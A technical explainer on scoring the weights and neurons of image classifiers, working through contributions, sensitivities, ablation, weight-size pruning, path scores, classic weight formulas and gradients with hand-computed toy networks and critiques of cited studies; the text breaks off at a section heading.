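# Attribution Methods for the Weights and Neurons of Image Classifiers

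## What it means to score a weight or a neuron

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores in layers of simple arithmetic, using large sets of numbers learned in training. An attribution method gives each part of the computation a number meant to express how much that part influenced a class score. Much of the literature is about scoring pixels and displaying the results as a heatmap over the image. The same arithmetic can also score the network's internal parts, its weights and neurons.

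"Influenced" has several reasonable meanings, and the same neuron can get different scores depending on which one is used. After surveying 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution results are meaningful only relative to the mathematical assumptions that define them.

### From pixels to a logit

A neuron, or unit, is one computed value in a layer. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias term) and passes the total through a nonlinearity. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on the input image. Without the ReLU, two layers of weighted sums would amount to a single weighted sum, and such a linear classifier learns only one template per class,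 as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out in their Stanford lecture slides, *Image Classification with CNNs*.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every value from the layer before. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small patch. Li and colleagues use the example of a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. At each position the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values under them, sums the products and adds one bias term. The filter fits in 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a map of 28 × 28 numbers, and six filters produce six maps. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) gives the general formula for one filter:

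Z(u,v) = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j K(c,i,j) · X(c, u+i, v+j) + b

Here X is the input, c runs over its channels, K is the filter, and b is the bias. Neither K nor b depends on the position (u,v), so the network applies the same filter everywhere. The classifier in that paper also contains max-pooling layers, which replace each 2 × 2 block of activations with its largest value.

The last layer has one output per class and no ReLU. Its raw output for a class is the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z_1, …, z_n into probabilities that sum to one:

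p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

Since 2021, transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but researchers who study the internal parts of networks still often work on convolutional ones.

### Weights, neurons and channels

A weight is a single number on the connection between two neurons. A channel is the set of all neurons in a convolutional layer that share one filter, with one neuron per image position. AlexNet is a well-known image classifier from 2012. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, its first layer has 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, which makes 290,400 neurons, each with 363 weights and one bias term. If every neuron had its own weights, the layer would need more than 100 million parameters. Because the 3,025 neurons in each channel share a filter, it needs only 34,848 weights and 96 bias terms. Setting one of those weights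 to zero can therefore change 3,025 neurons, while setting one neuron to zero changes one position of one channel.

Terminology varies between papers, which can mislead readers who compare results. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, call a single weight a "weight-level neuron", and for most of the paper simply a "neuron". They state that zeroing a weight removes one connection and is a different operation from switching off a whole unit. A reader who skips that passage would mistake their findings about weight size for findings about whole neurons.

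### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one logit:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 + 1)
y = 2·h1 − h2 + 1

The network has six weights and three bias terms (−1, +1 and +1). Its input is an "image" of two pixels, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The forward pass, the computation from input to output, is as follows.

| Value | Weighted sum plus bias term | Result |
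|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2·1 + 1·2 − 1 = 3 | ReLU(3) = 3 |
| h2 | −1·1 + 1·2 + 1 = 2 | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| y | 2·3 − 1·2 + 1 = 5 | 5 (no ReLU) |

### Contribution, sensitivity and removal

One measure of how much h1 mattered to the logit of 5 is its contribution, which is its activation times its outgoing weight, or 3 · 2 = 6. The neuron h2 contributes −2 and the bias term 1, and together these make up the whole logit, 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. Activation alone is a poor measure of influence because a neuron like h2 can be active and still lower the logit. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, where ReLU activations are never negative but the contributions of hidden units to the logit can be positive or negative.

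Another answer is the sensitivity, the rate at which y changes with h1. Raising h1 from 3 to 3.1 raises y from 5 to 5.2, so the sensitivity is 2, and it would still be 2 if h1 were 300. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that a contribution is measured in units of the output, while a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input.

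Ranking inputs by sensitivity can give the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both rankings can be correct because they serve different purposes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

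The third answer comes from removal, or ablation. Setting h1 to zero gives y = 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The logit falls from 5 to −1, a drop of 6, which equals the contribution. The two agree because y is a linear function of h1 and h2, so setting h1 to zero removes the term 2·h1 and leaves the other terms unchanged. The same holds at the last hidden layer of any classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, provided that removal means setting to zero. Some researchers substitute a typical value instead. If h1 were typically 1, that substitution would lower y by only 4.

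The agreement can fail further from the output. The input x1 adds 2 to the sum inside h1 and −1 to the sum inside h2. Scoring x1 requires a rule for carrying those amounts through the ReLUs to y. The simplest rule multiplies each amount by the weights between it and y, and drops any path through a neuron that is off. This gives x1 a score of 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 5. Removal also gives 5, since setting x1 = 0 makes h1 = 1, h2 = 3 and y = 0.

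If the image changes to x1 = 4, x2 = 2, then h1 = 9, the sum inside h2 is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, so h2 = 0, and y = 19. The rule credits x1 with 8·2 = 16, all through h1. Removing x1 lowers y to 0, a drop of 19. The remaining 3 comes from h2, which is 0 when x1 = 4 and rises to 3 when x1 is removed.

Max-pooling has a similar effect. If the two largest activations in a block are 0.9 and 0.8, the next layer receives 0.9, yet removing the larger activation lowers the value passed on by only 0.1, because 0.8 takes its place. Ancona and colleagues compared five attribution methods for inputs, including removal of a single input, and proved more generally that the scores match the effect of removing every group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five methods give identical scores.

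### What the scores are for

Which quantity to use depends on the task. Contribution is the right one for tracing a misclassification, because it shows which channels raised the wrong logit on that image. Melander and colleagues summed contributions over all positions of a channel, looked for channels that act together, and used the result to choose which channels to remove. Removing 2% of the channels they had selected for the class "black widow" greatly reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on that class and left its accuracy on other classes largely intact.

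Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting weights or neurons, so it depends on the removal effect. In practice, though, engineers often delete the smallest weights and assume the effect will be slight.

Scores can also be used to check what a classifier relies on. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly each one's reconstruction of a photograph of a Birman cat concentrated on the tail, then removed 70% of the channels in three different orders. The probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when the tail channels were removed last. This is decent evidence that the tail channels mattered to the classification, though the ranking came from a single photograph.

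### One image, a class or a dataset

A contribution is specific to one image. On the image (1, 2), the neuron h1 contributes 6 and h2 contributes −2, while on (4, 2) they contribute 18 and 0. The weights don't change between images, so a score computed from weights alone is the same for both.

Scoring a neuron for a whole class requires combining its scores across images. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) define a neuron's influence as the sensitivity of an output to that neuron, averaged over a chosen "distribution of interest", which may be a single image, all images of cats, or an entire dataset. They tested the class average on VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, by switching off neurons in a fully connected layer in order of influence. Using one ranking for the whole class lowered the output almost as fast as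 using a separate ranking for each image, so much the same neurons in that layer mattered across images of a class. They also tried keeping only the most influential neurons for a class, fewer than a quarter of the layer. For "chainsaw", this raised the share of images the network recognised from 14% to 71%, compared with 21% when neurons were chosen by average activation. These tests covered only five randomly selected classes and one layer near the output. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average.

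Some measures are defined only for a whole dataset. Chen and colleagues measure a weight's importance by the test accuracy lost when they delete it, the test accuracy lost when they perturb it, and the test accuracy still lost after they retrain without it. They warn that a weight important by one of these measures may not be important by the others.

### Logit, probability or loss

The scores so far explain the logit y. Explaining the probability instead can give completely different scores. If the small network has a second class with logit y′ = 2·h1 − 3, which equals 3 on the original image, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Removing h1 lowers both logits by 6, to y = −1 and y′ = −3, so the probability stays at 0.88. The neuron therefore contributes 6 to the logit y and nothing to the probability.

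Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, infer that two trained networks could give identical probabilities but have very different logit sensitivities. They built such a pair in a companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), by altering VGG19, a relative of VGG16. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network classified images exactly as before. They then tested Grad-CAM, a method that weights channels by their gradients. It highlighted the top-left corner whatever the image showed when applied to the altered network's logits, but gave the same maps as for the original network when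 applied to the probabilities.

A difference between two logits avoids this problem because the common amount cancels. Leino and colleagues use a difference between two class scores to ask why VGG16 labels a car "sports car" rather than "convertible", and they find that the most influential channel responds to the hard top. Probabilities already involve this kind of comparison. According to a theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a Grad-CAM map for the probability of a class is a weighted sum of the differences between its logit map and those of the other classes.

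Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, argues for working with logits because all sensitivities of the probability shrink towards zero when the classifier is most confident. The probability p_c changes with its own logit at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), which is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.88 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999.

The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is a third option. For an image whose true class is c, the usual loss is −log p_c, and its sensitivity to any neuron is the sensitivity of p_c divided by −p_c. On a single image, the loss and the probability therefore give sensitivities with opposite signs, but ranking the neurons by the absolute value of either sensitivity gives the same order. Computing the loss requires the true label, but the loss can be compared across images of all classes, which makes it suitable for scoring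 over a whole dataset.

Researchers have not settled whether the target should be a class's logit or its probability. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite. In its tests, Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better on probabilities, and methods that average gradients along a path did better on logits. Those tests scored pixels, so they apply only loosely to neurons. Logits remain the usual target, and Sarpong and Commey define attribution for classifiers in terms of them. When the target is a logit, a large score for a neuron means that the neuron raised that class's logit, but it may have raised another class's logit just as much.

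## Weight size and normalised contribution shares

The simplest score for a weight is its absolute value, |w|, which can be computed without images or labels. Magnitude pruning uses this score to delete a network's smallest weights, and engineers often retrain the rest. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, call it the "workhorse of the field" and note that surveys of pruning have had trouble showing a consistent improvement over it. People who inspect networks by hand also use weight size. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, generally look at a neuron's largest weights first, but say they don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour the many small weights explain.

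The argument for scoring a weight by its size, |w|, is that setting a weight of 0.01 to zero changes the network less than setting a weight of 2 to zero. But the effect on a logit also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies and on what later layers do with the product, and |w| reflects neither. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) describes earlier researchers' objection that small weights can be necessary for low error.

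### One function, many sets of weights

Weight size has a more basic defect, which is that the function a network computes does not determine it. For any positive number, such as 10, ReLU(10·z) = 10·ReLU(z). So in the small network from the previous section we can multiply h1's incoming weights and bias term by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h1 = ReLU(20·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)
h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 + 1)
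y = 0.2·h1 − h2 + 1

On the image (1, 2), h1 is now 30 instead of 3, and the logit is 0.2·30 − 2 + 1 = 5, as before. The two networks give the same logit on every image, and deleting a given weight has the same effect in both.

| Weight | Size | Size after rescaling | Logit after deletion (5 before) | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
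| x2 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| h1 to y | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | 8 |
| h2 to y | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Deleting the weight from h1 to y changes the logit more than deleting any other weight. That weight ties for largest in the original network but is the smallest in the rescaled one, where magnitude pruning would delete it first. Even without the rescaling, size is only a rough guide to a weight's effect, since deleting the four weights of size 1 one at a time changes the logit by −4, −1, +2 and +2.

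Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested how rescaling affects pruning by weight size. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They multiplied randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and divided the next layer's weights to match, so the network still computed the same function. They then pruned the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. With 40% of the weights pruned, accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 68.8% without rescaling. With 80% pruned, it was 15.8%, compared with 66.5%. With 10% pruned, rescaling made almost no difference.

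The path score in the table is their alternative. Each path from an input or bias term to the output has a value, the product of the absolute weights along it, and a weight's score is the sum of the values of all paths through it. The weight from x1 to h1 lies on one path and scores 2·2 = 4, or 20·0.2 = 4 after rescaling. Gonon and colleagues proved that deleting a weight can't change the output by more than its path score times the largest absolute input value (or times 1, if every input is smaller than 1). On the image (1, 2), the limit for the weight from x2 to h1 is 2·2 = 4, and deleting that weight changes the output by exactly 4. Pruning by path score gave 68.6% at the 40% level and 66.0% at the 80% level, with or without rescaling. On an ordinary trained network, it does about as well as pruning by weight size.

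Plain size probably does so well there because of how the network was trained. Gonon and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Among the rescaled versions of a ReLU neuron like h1, this penalty is lowest when the squares of the incoming and outgoing parameters have equal totals, so training discourages lopsided versions like the one above. Batch normalisation, which many classifiers use, including ResNets, makes size less reliable again. It brings each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned scale factor. During training, it cancels any change in the overall size of a channel's incoming weights, so the next layer needs no compensating change.

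### Testing the largest weights

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether large weights are the important ones. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 in a hundred classes. They ranked all the weights in a network by size, divided the ranking into ten equal intervals and ran three experiments on the intervals.

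In the overlap experiment, the researchers deleted weights one at a time, measured test accuracy after each deletion, and ranked the weights again by the accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the top tenth in this ranking were also among the largest tenth of the weights, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Size therefore carries some information about importance, but most of the weights that were most important by this measure were outside the largest tenth.

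I would not lean on that last figure, because noise alone could produce much of it.

The test set held 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Deleting one weight seldom changes more than a few predictions, so a huge number of weights are tied or differ by a single image. Shuffling the tied weights pulls the overlap towards 10%, whatever the true relationship. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that single-weight deletions are close to noise in large networks and consider the ranking most reliable on LeNet.

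The formula they print for the overlap cannot be the one behind their curve. For interval m it is

R_m = (|A_m ∩ W_m| − |A_(m−1) ∩ W_(m−1)|) / (N_m − N_(m−1))

W_m is the set of the N_m largest weights, and A_m is the set of the N_m weights with the most effect on accuracy. By the tenth interval both sets contain all N weights, so the ten numerators add up to N. Each denominator is N/10, so the ten values must add up to 10 and average 1. Even unrelated rankings would give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9. But the plotted values start near 0.25 and then mostly fall. In an appendix, where Chen and colleagues repeat the test with LeNet on images of price charts, the ten values average 0.13. They probably compared each tenth of the weights by size with the matching tenth by effect, for which chance overlap is 10% throughout. The 25% figure still holds because both definitions agree on the top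 interval. In the appendix, the top overlap for LeNet is 42%, as one would expect if noise lowers the figure in bigger networks, although the images differ too.

In the perturbation experiment, Chen and colleagues changed all the weights in one interval by the same operation and recorded the loss of accuracy. Adding a constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. Adding the same constant to the next tenth lowered it by 15 points, compared with 1 point for the smallest tenth and 6 points for a random tenth. Dividing the largest tenth by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points, but division changes large weights most by construction, so the additive test is fairer. The Mini-ImageNet results are harder to accept. Chen and colleagues list a loss of 72 points for ResNet-18, which is more accuracy than the network appears to have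 had, since the scale of their accuracy plot ends at about 40%.

In the retraining experiment, Chen and colleagues set the weights in one interval to zero, froze them there and trained the remaining weights for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data). The networks recovered from the loss of any interval except the largest tenth. Dividing that tenth more finely showed that the damage retraining could not repair came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. According to the abstract, removing the largest tenth leaves accuracy 10–20% below baseline, but in the body both ResNets fall to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance for ten classes and about 70 points below their starting accuracy.

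Batch normalisation could explain a collapse of that kind. Its scale factors usually start at 1, far above typical convolutional weights. A standard ResNet-18 has only 4,800 of them (0.04% of its parameters), and a ResNet-50 has 26,560 (0.11%). If the ranking included them, they would fill the top of it. Setting them all to zero and freezing them would make the first layer's output identical for every image, and retraining could not then lift accuracy above chance. LeNet-5, which has no batch normalisation, stayed above chance. Chen and colleagues exclude bias terms from the ranking but don't mention scale factors, so this explanation is a guess, which they could check in minutes. They warn that removing the largest tenth may take away too much capacity, and that they report no variance estimates or significance tests.

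### Multiplying size by something else

Better pruning scores tend to multiply |w| by a second quantity. Berman and colleagues use the square root of the weight's Fisher information, which is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability to that weight. Rescaling a neuron's incoming weights by 10 divides their sensitivities by 10, so the product stays the same.

They compared the scores on a fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with five random seeds. They didn't retrain after pruning, so that differences in accuracy would come from the ranking alone. Averaged over all pruning levels, the product kept between 1.02 and 1.41 times as much accuracy as plain size, as long as they recomputed it during pruning. The largest gain came from the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, where removing 60%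 of the parameters by size halved the accuracy, while removing the same share by the product kept 97% of it. Fisher information without the weight's size did worse than plain size in three of the four cases and no better in the fourth. Weight size therefore appears to be useful, but mostly as one factor in a product.

The choice of score may also matter less than the rest of the pruning procedure. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) describes a control mechanism that uses measured accuracy to guide the pruning of VGG16. Adding this mechanism to magnitude pruning raised the area under the accuracy curve from 0.429 to 0.812. Keeping the mechanism but replacing weight size with relevance raised the area only slightly further, to 0.864.

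Another successful choice for the second factor is the activation that the weight multiplies. Berman and colleagues describe Wanda, a pruning method that scores a weight by its size times the norm of its input activation, and report that it recovers much of the performance of methods that need far more compute. On a single image, this product is the absolute value of the weight's contribution. For h1's outgoing weight, it is 6 in both the original network (2·3) and the rescaled one (0.2·30).

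### Garson's and Olden's formulas

Researchers had been combining weights into importance scores long before anyone pruned a ResNet. In the 1990s many of them used networks with a single hidden layer to predict things like bankruptcies, and they wanted to know which input variables mattered. David Garson's method of 1991 divides each hidden neuron's outgoing weight among the inputs in proportion to their absolute incoming weights. With w_ij for the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and v_j for the weight from j to the output, input i receives

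G_i = Σ_j |v_j| · |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

and dividing by the sum of all the G_i turns the scores into shares. In the small network, h1 passes two-thirds of its outgoing 2 to x1, and h2 passes half of its outgoing 1. So x1 gets 1.83 out of 3, or 61%, and x2 gets 39%.

Published versions of the formula differ. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give the version above. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021) prints a version with |v_j| in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels, so the outgoing weights have no effect. This version gives x1 a share of 58%, which rescaling does not change. In the version that keeps the outgoing weights, rescaling h1 by 10 lowers x1's share from 61% to 53%.

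Because Garson's formula uses absolute values, it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Julian Olden's connection weights keep the signs and skip the division:

C_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j

This gives x1 a score of 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 5 and x2 a score of 1·2 + 1·(−1) = 1. Rescaling changes neither score, because each factor of 1/10 cancels a factor of 10. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared the connection weights method with the alternatives on simulated data in which they had set each variable's true importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's formula did worst, although ecologists used it most. However, the true ranking reflected each variable's importance in the data, and a trained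 network may not rely on its inputs in the same proportions.

Signed products also have a weakness, because opposite effects can cancel. Voss and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, another image classifier. Some of its neurons detect boundaries between finely and coarsely textured regions, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture can excite such a neuron along one route and inhibit it along another. The products of the weights across two layers then sum to about zero, even though fine texture strongly affects the neuron in both directions. Products of absolute weights can't cancel, but they can overstate the effect. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) proves that they give an upper limit on a hidden unit's sensitivity. For x2 in the small network, the same calculation gives a limit of 3, while the actual sensitivity on the image (1,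 2) is 1.

All of these formulas also leave out the nonlinearity. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out that connection weights ignore every bias term and activation function. It also describes a version for single images that multiplies each score by the input value. On the image (4, 2), where h2 is inactive, this version gives x1 a score of 5·4 = 20 instead of the 16 that comes from the active path alone. An inactive neuron's outgoing weights don't reflect its importance, so *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) considers such measures unlikely to work well in deeper networks.

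Mak and Blanning proposed a partial fix. They multiplied each product w_ij · v_j by the slope of the hidden neuron's nonlinearity, averaged over the training data, and then divided by a total of absolute values. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so h2 has an average slope of 0.5 over the two images (1, 2) and (4, 2). The scores become 4.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, or 75% and 25%. Mak and Blanning also broke each input's share down by hidden neuron, an early example of scoring the internal parts of a network. They tested the measure on a network trained on the judgments of 36 business students to predict whether a company should launch a product. Their measure, Garson's and a third based on weights all ranked the firm's market position first, while three methods that don't use a neural network ranked expected growth in demand first. The correct ranking was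 unknown, so the test couldn't show which result was right.

### Shares of a logit

Using the activations on an actual image removes the need to average slopes. Turning the contributions on the image (1, 2) into shares requires dividing them by a total, and there are at least three totals to choose from. Signed shares divide each contribution by the sum of all contributions, which is the logit. Absolute shares take absolute values before summing and dividing. Positive-only shares set negative contributions to zero, then divide by the sum of the rest.

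| Part | Contribution | Signed share | Absolute share | Positive-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 120% | 67% | 86% |
| h2 | −2 | −40% | 22% | 0% |
| Bias term | 1 | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Total | 5 | 5/5 | 9/9 | 7/7 |

Signed shares preserve the most information, since multiplying them by the logit, here 5, recovers the contributions. However, a share can exceed 100%, and the shares become unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. On a blank image, (0, 0), h1 is off, h2 contributes −1 and the bias term contributes 1, so the logit is 0 and the signed shares are undefined.

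| Image | Contribution of h2 | Bias term | Logit | Signed share of h2 | Signed share of bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −900% | 1,000% |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| (0, 0.1) | −1.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1,100% | −1,000% |

The contribution of h2 hardly changes between these images, but its share ranges from −900% to 1,100%. In the last row, h2 pushes the logit down but has a large positive share because the logit itself is negative. Averaging signed shares over many images is therefore risky, since a few images with logits near zero can dominate the result.

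Absolute shares stay between 0% and 100%, and they are defined unless every contribution is zero. On the three images above, h2 gets 47%, 50% and 52%. Absolute shares don't show direction, so a reader who sees 22% for h2 can't tell that removing it would raise the logit from 5 to 7. Restoring the signs after the division gives 67%, −22% and 11%. These add up to 56%, which is the logit of 5 divided by the total absolute contribution of 9, so the sum also measures how much the contributions cancel.

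Positive-only shares show just how the support for a class divides among the parts that support it. They are suitable for displaying the evidence in favour of the class, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to remove, because they give h2 0%, the same as a neuron that is off. On the blank image, the bias term gets 100%, although the logit is zero.

Every kind of share discards the total contribution. On the image (4, 2), the contributions are 18, 0 and 1, so the signed share of h1 is 18/19, or 95%. On the image (1, 2), h1 contributes only a third as much, but its signed share is higher, at 120%. Comparing a neuron across images therefore requires either its contributions or its shares reported with the totals.

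Shares of a logit also change when the same constant is added to every class's logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. Adding 100 to the output bias term of every class raises the logit on the image (1, 2) to 105 and cuts the signed share of h1 from 120% to under 6%. Its absolute share also drops to under 6%. Leaving the bias term out of the total avoids this, but the shares then no longer account for the whole logit.

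The same division works one layer further back. The sum inside h1 is 3, with 2 from x1, 2 from x2 and −1 from the bias term, which gives signed shares of 67%, 67% and −33%. Layer-wise relevance propagation is based on repeating this division layer by layer, from the logit back to the pixels.

### Shares of training updates

Shares can also be calculated from parameter changes during training, rather than from a logit. One informal experiment did this to test whether the training process shows where a network stores what it has learned. The experimenter trained a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 2 outputs to tell 1s and 7s from 6s and 8s in MNIST, one image at a time. For each parameter, a was the total absolute change caused by images of 1s and 7s, and b was the total caused by images of 6s and 8s. The parameter's score was the share a/(a + b).

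To test the score, the experimenter made four copies of the network and trained each one further, leaving out a different one of the four digits each time. If c is the difference in a parameter between the copies trained without 7s and without 1s (the first group), and d is the difference between the copies trained without 8s and without 6s (the second group), then c/(c + d) expresses how far the parameter's final value depended on which digit of the first group the network saw. The update shares accounted for 28% of the variance in this ratio for weights and 17% for bias terms. The hidden neurons used a smooth version of ReLU. With sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, the experimenter had found no such correlation and could not explain why.

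This is very weak evidence about influence. The experimenter never deleted a parameter or measured its effect on a logit, so the correlation only links changes during training to further changes during training. The correlation could also arise because a neuron that is active mostly on 1s and 7s will receive most of its updates from those digits in both phases. The 78,400 incoming weights are far from independent, since they form clusters that seem to correspond to single hidden neurons, and many of them come from pixels at the edge of the image that are almost always blank. All the results come from one small network. The share a/(a + b) also discards the amount of change, so a parameter that barely moved for either group of digits can get the same 50% as one that both groups changed a great deal.

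## Gradients with respect to weights and neurons

Measuring each weight's effect by deleting it takes one run of the network per weight, or about 11 million runs per image for ResNet-18. Backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient of a logit with respect to every weight and neuron, which measures how sensitive the logit is to each of them. Training uses the same algorithm to compute the gradients of the loss.

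### Backpropagation by hand

Take a neuron with the weighted sum z = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + b, where a1, a2 and so on are the activations it receives. Raising w1 by a small amount ε raises z by ε·a1. If the logit y changes at the rate δ when z changes, y rises by ε·a1·δ. So the gradient for the weight is

∂y/∂w1 = a1 · δ

or the sending neuron's activation times the gradient at the receiving neuron's weighted sum. For a bias term, the gradient is just δ.

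Backpropagation computes the δ values from the output backwards. In the small network, the logit is a weighted sum, so its δ is 1. The neuron h1 feeds y through a weight of 2, so the gradient at h1 is 2. On the image (1, 2), its ReLU is on and has a slope of 1, so δ at the sum inside h1 is also 2. For h2, the same steps give −1. In larger networks, the gradient at a neuron that feeds several others is the sum of the gradients passed back from each of them, and a ReLU that is off passes back zero.

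| Weight | Value | Sending activation | δ at receiver | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Fall in logit on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 to h2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| h1 to y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| h2 to y | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

In a convolutional layer, one weight acts at every position of the image, so its gradient is the sum of a·δ over all positions.

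### Weight times gradient

A weight's gradient alone is a poor predictor of how much deleting the weight will change the logit. The weight from x2 to h1 has the largest gradient in the table, but deleting the weight from h1 to y changes the logit more. Multiplying each gradient by its weight fixes this. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so if we treat the logit as a linear function of the weight (a first-order estimate), the logit falls by w·∂y/∂w.

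On the image (1, 2), the estimate is exact for all six weights because no single deletion switches a ReLU on or off. On (4, 2), it fails for the weight from x1 to h2. The gradient and the product are both zero because h2 is off, but deleting the weight turns h2 on and lowers the logit from 19 to 16. Gradients also miss effects that have saturated (levelled off), which is the main reason for measuring change from a baseline instead.

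The same estimate works for neurons. Setting a neuron's activation a to zero changes it by −a, so activation times gradient estimates the fall in the logit. At the last hidden layer, this product is the neuron's contribution to the logit. For neurons in earlier layers, the estimate uses the gradient through all the later layers.

The products also stay the same under the rescaling that makes weight size unreliable. Rescaling h1 by 10, as before, cuts the gradients of its incoming weights from 2 and 4 to 0.2 and 0.4 and raises the gradient of its outgoing weight from 3 to 30, but the products are still 4, 4 and 6. A raw gradient measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to a weight, and adding 0.1 has less effect once a weight of 2 has been rescaled to 20. The product measures the effect of a proportional change, and raising the weight by 1% has the same effect before and after rescaling.

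### A network that is only a product

An even simpler network shows how misleading raw gradients can be. It has no inputs or ReLUs, and its output is the product of its weights, like the value of a single path through a deep network. With weights of 0.5, 2 and 4, the output is 4.

| Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
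| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

When a network's output is the product of three weights, the gradient for each weight is the product of the other two, so smaller weights get larger gradients. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives all three the same score.

Deleting either the weight of 4 or the weight of 0.5 reduces the output to zero, so the weight of 4 does not deserve more credit just because it amplifies the signal while the other shrinks it. Rescaling can also turn the weights into 4, 2 and 0.5 without changing the output, and any score that favours large weights would then reverse its ranking of the first and last layers.

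Raw gradients do rank weights correctly when the goal is instead to choose where to make a small edit. Adding 0.1 to the weight of 0.5 raises the output by 0.8, while adding 0.1 to the weight of 4 raises it by only 0.1.

### Optimal Brain Damage

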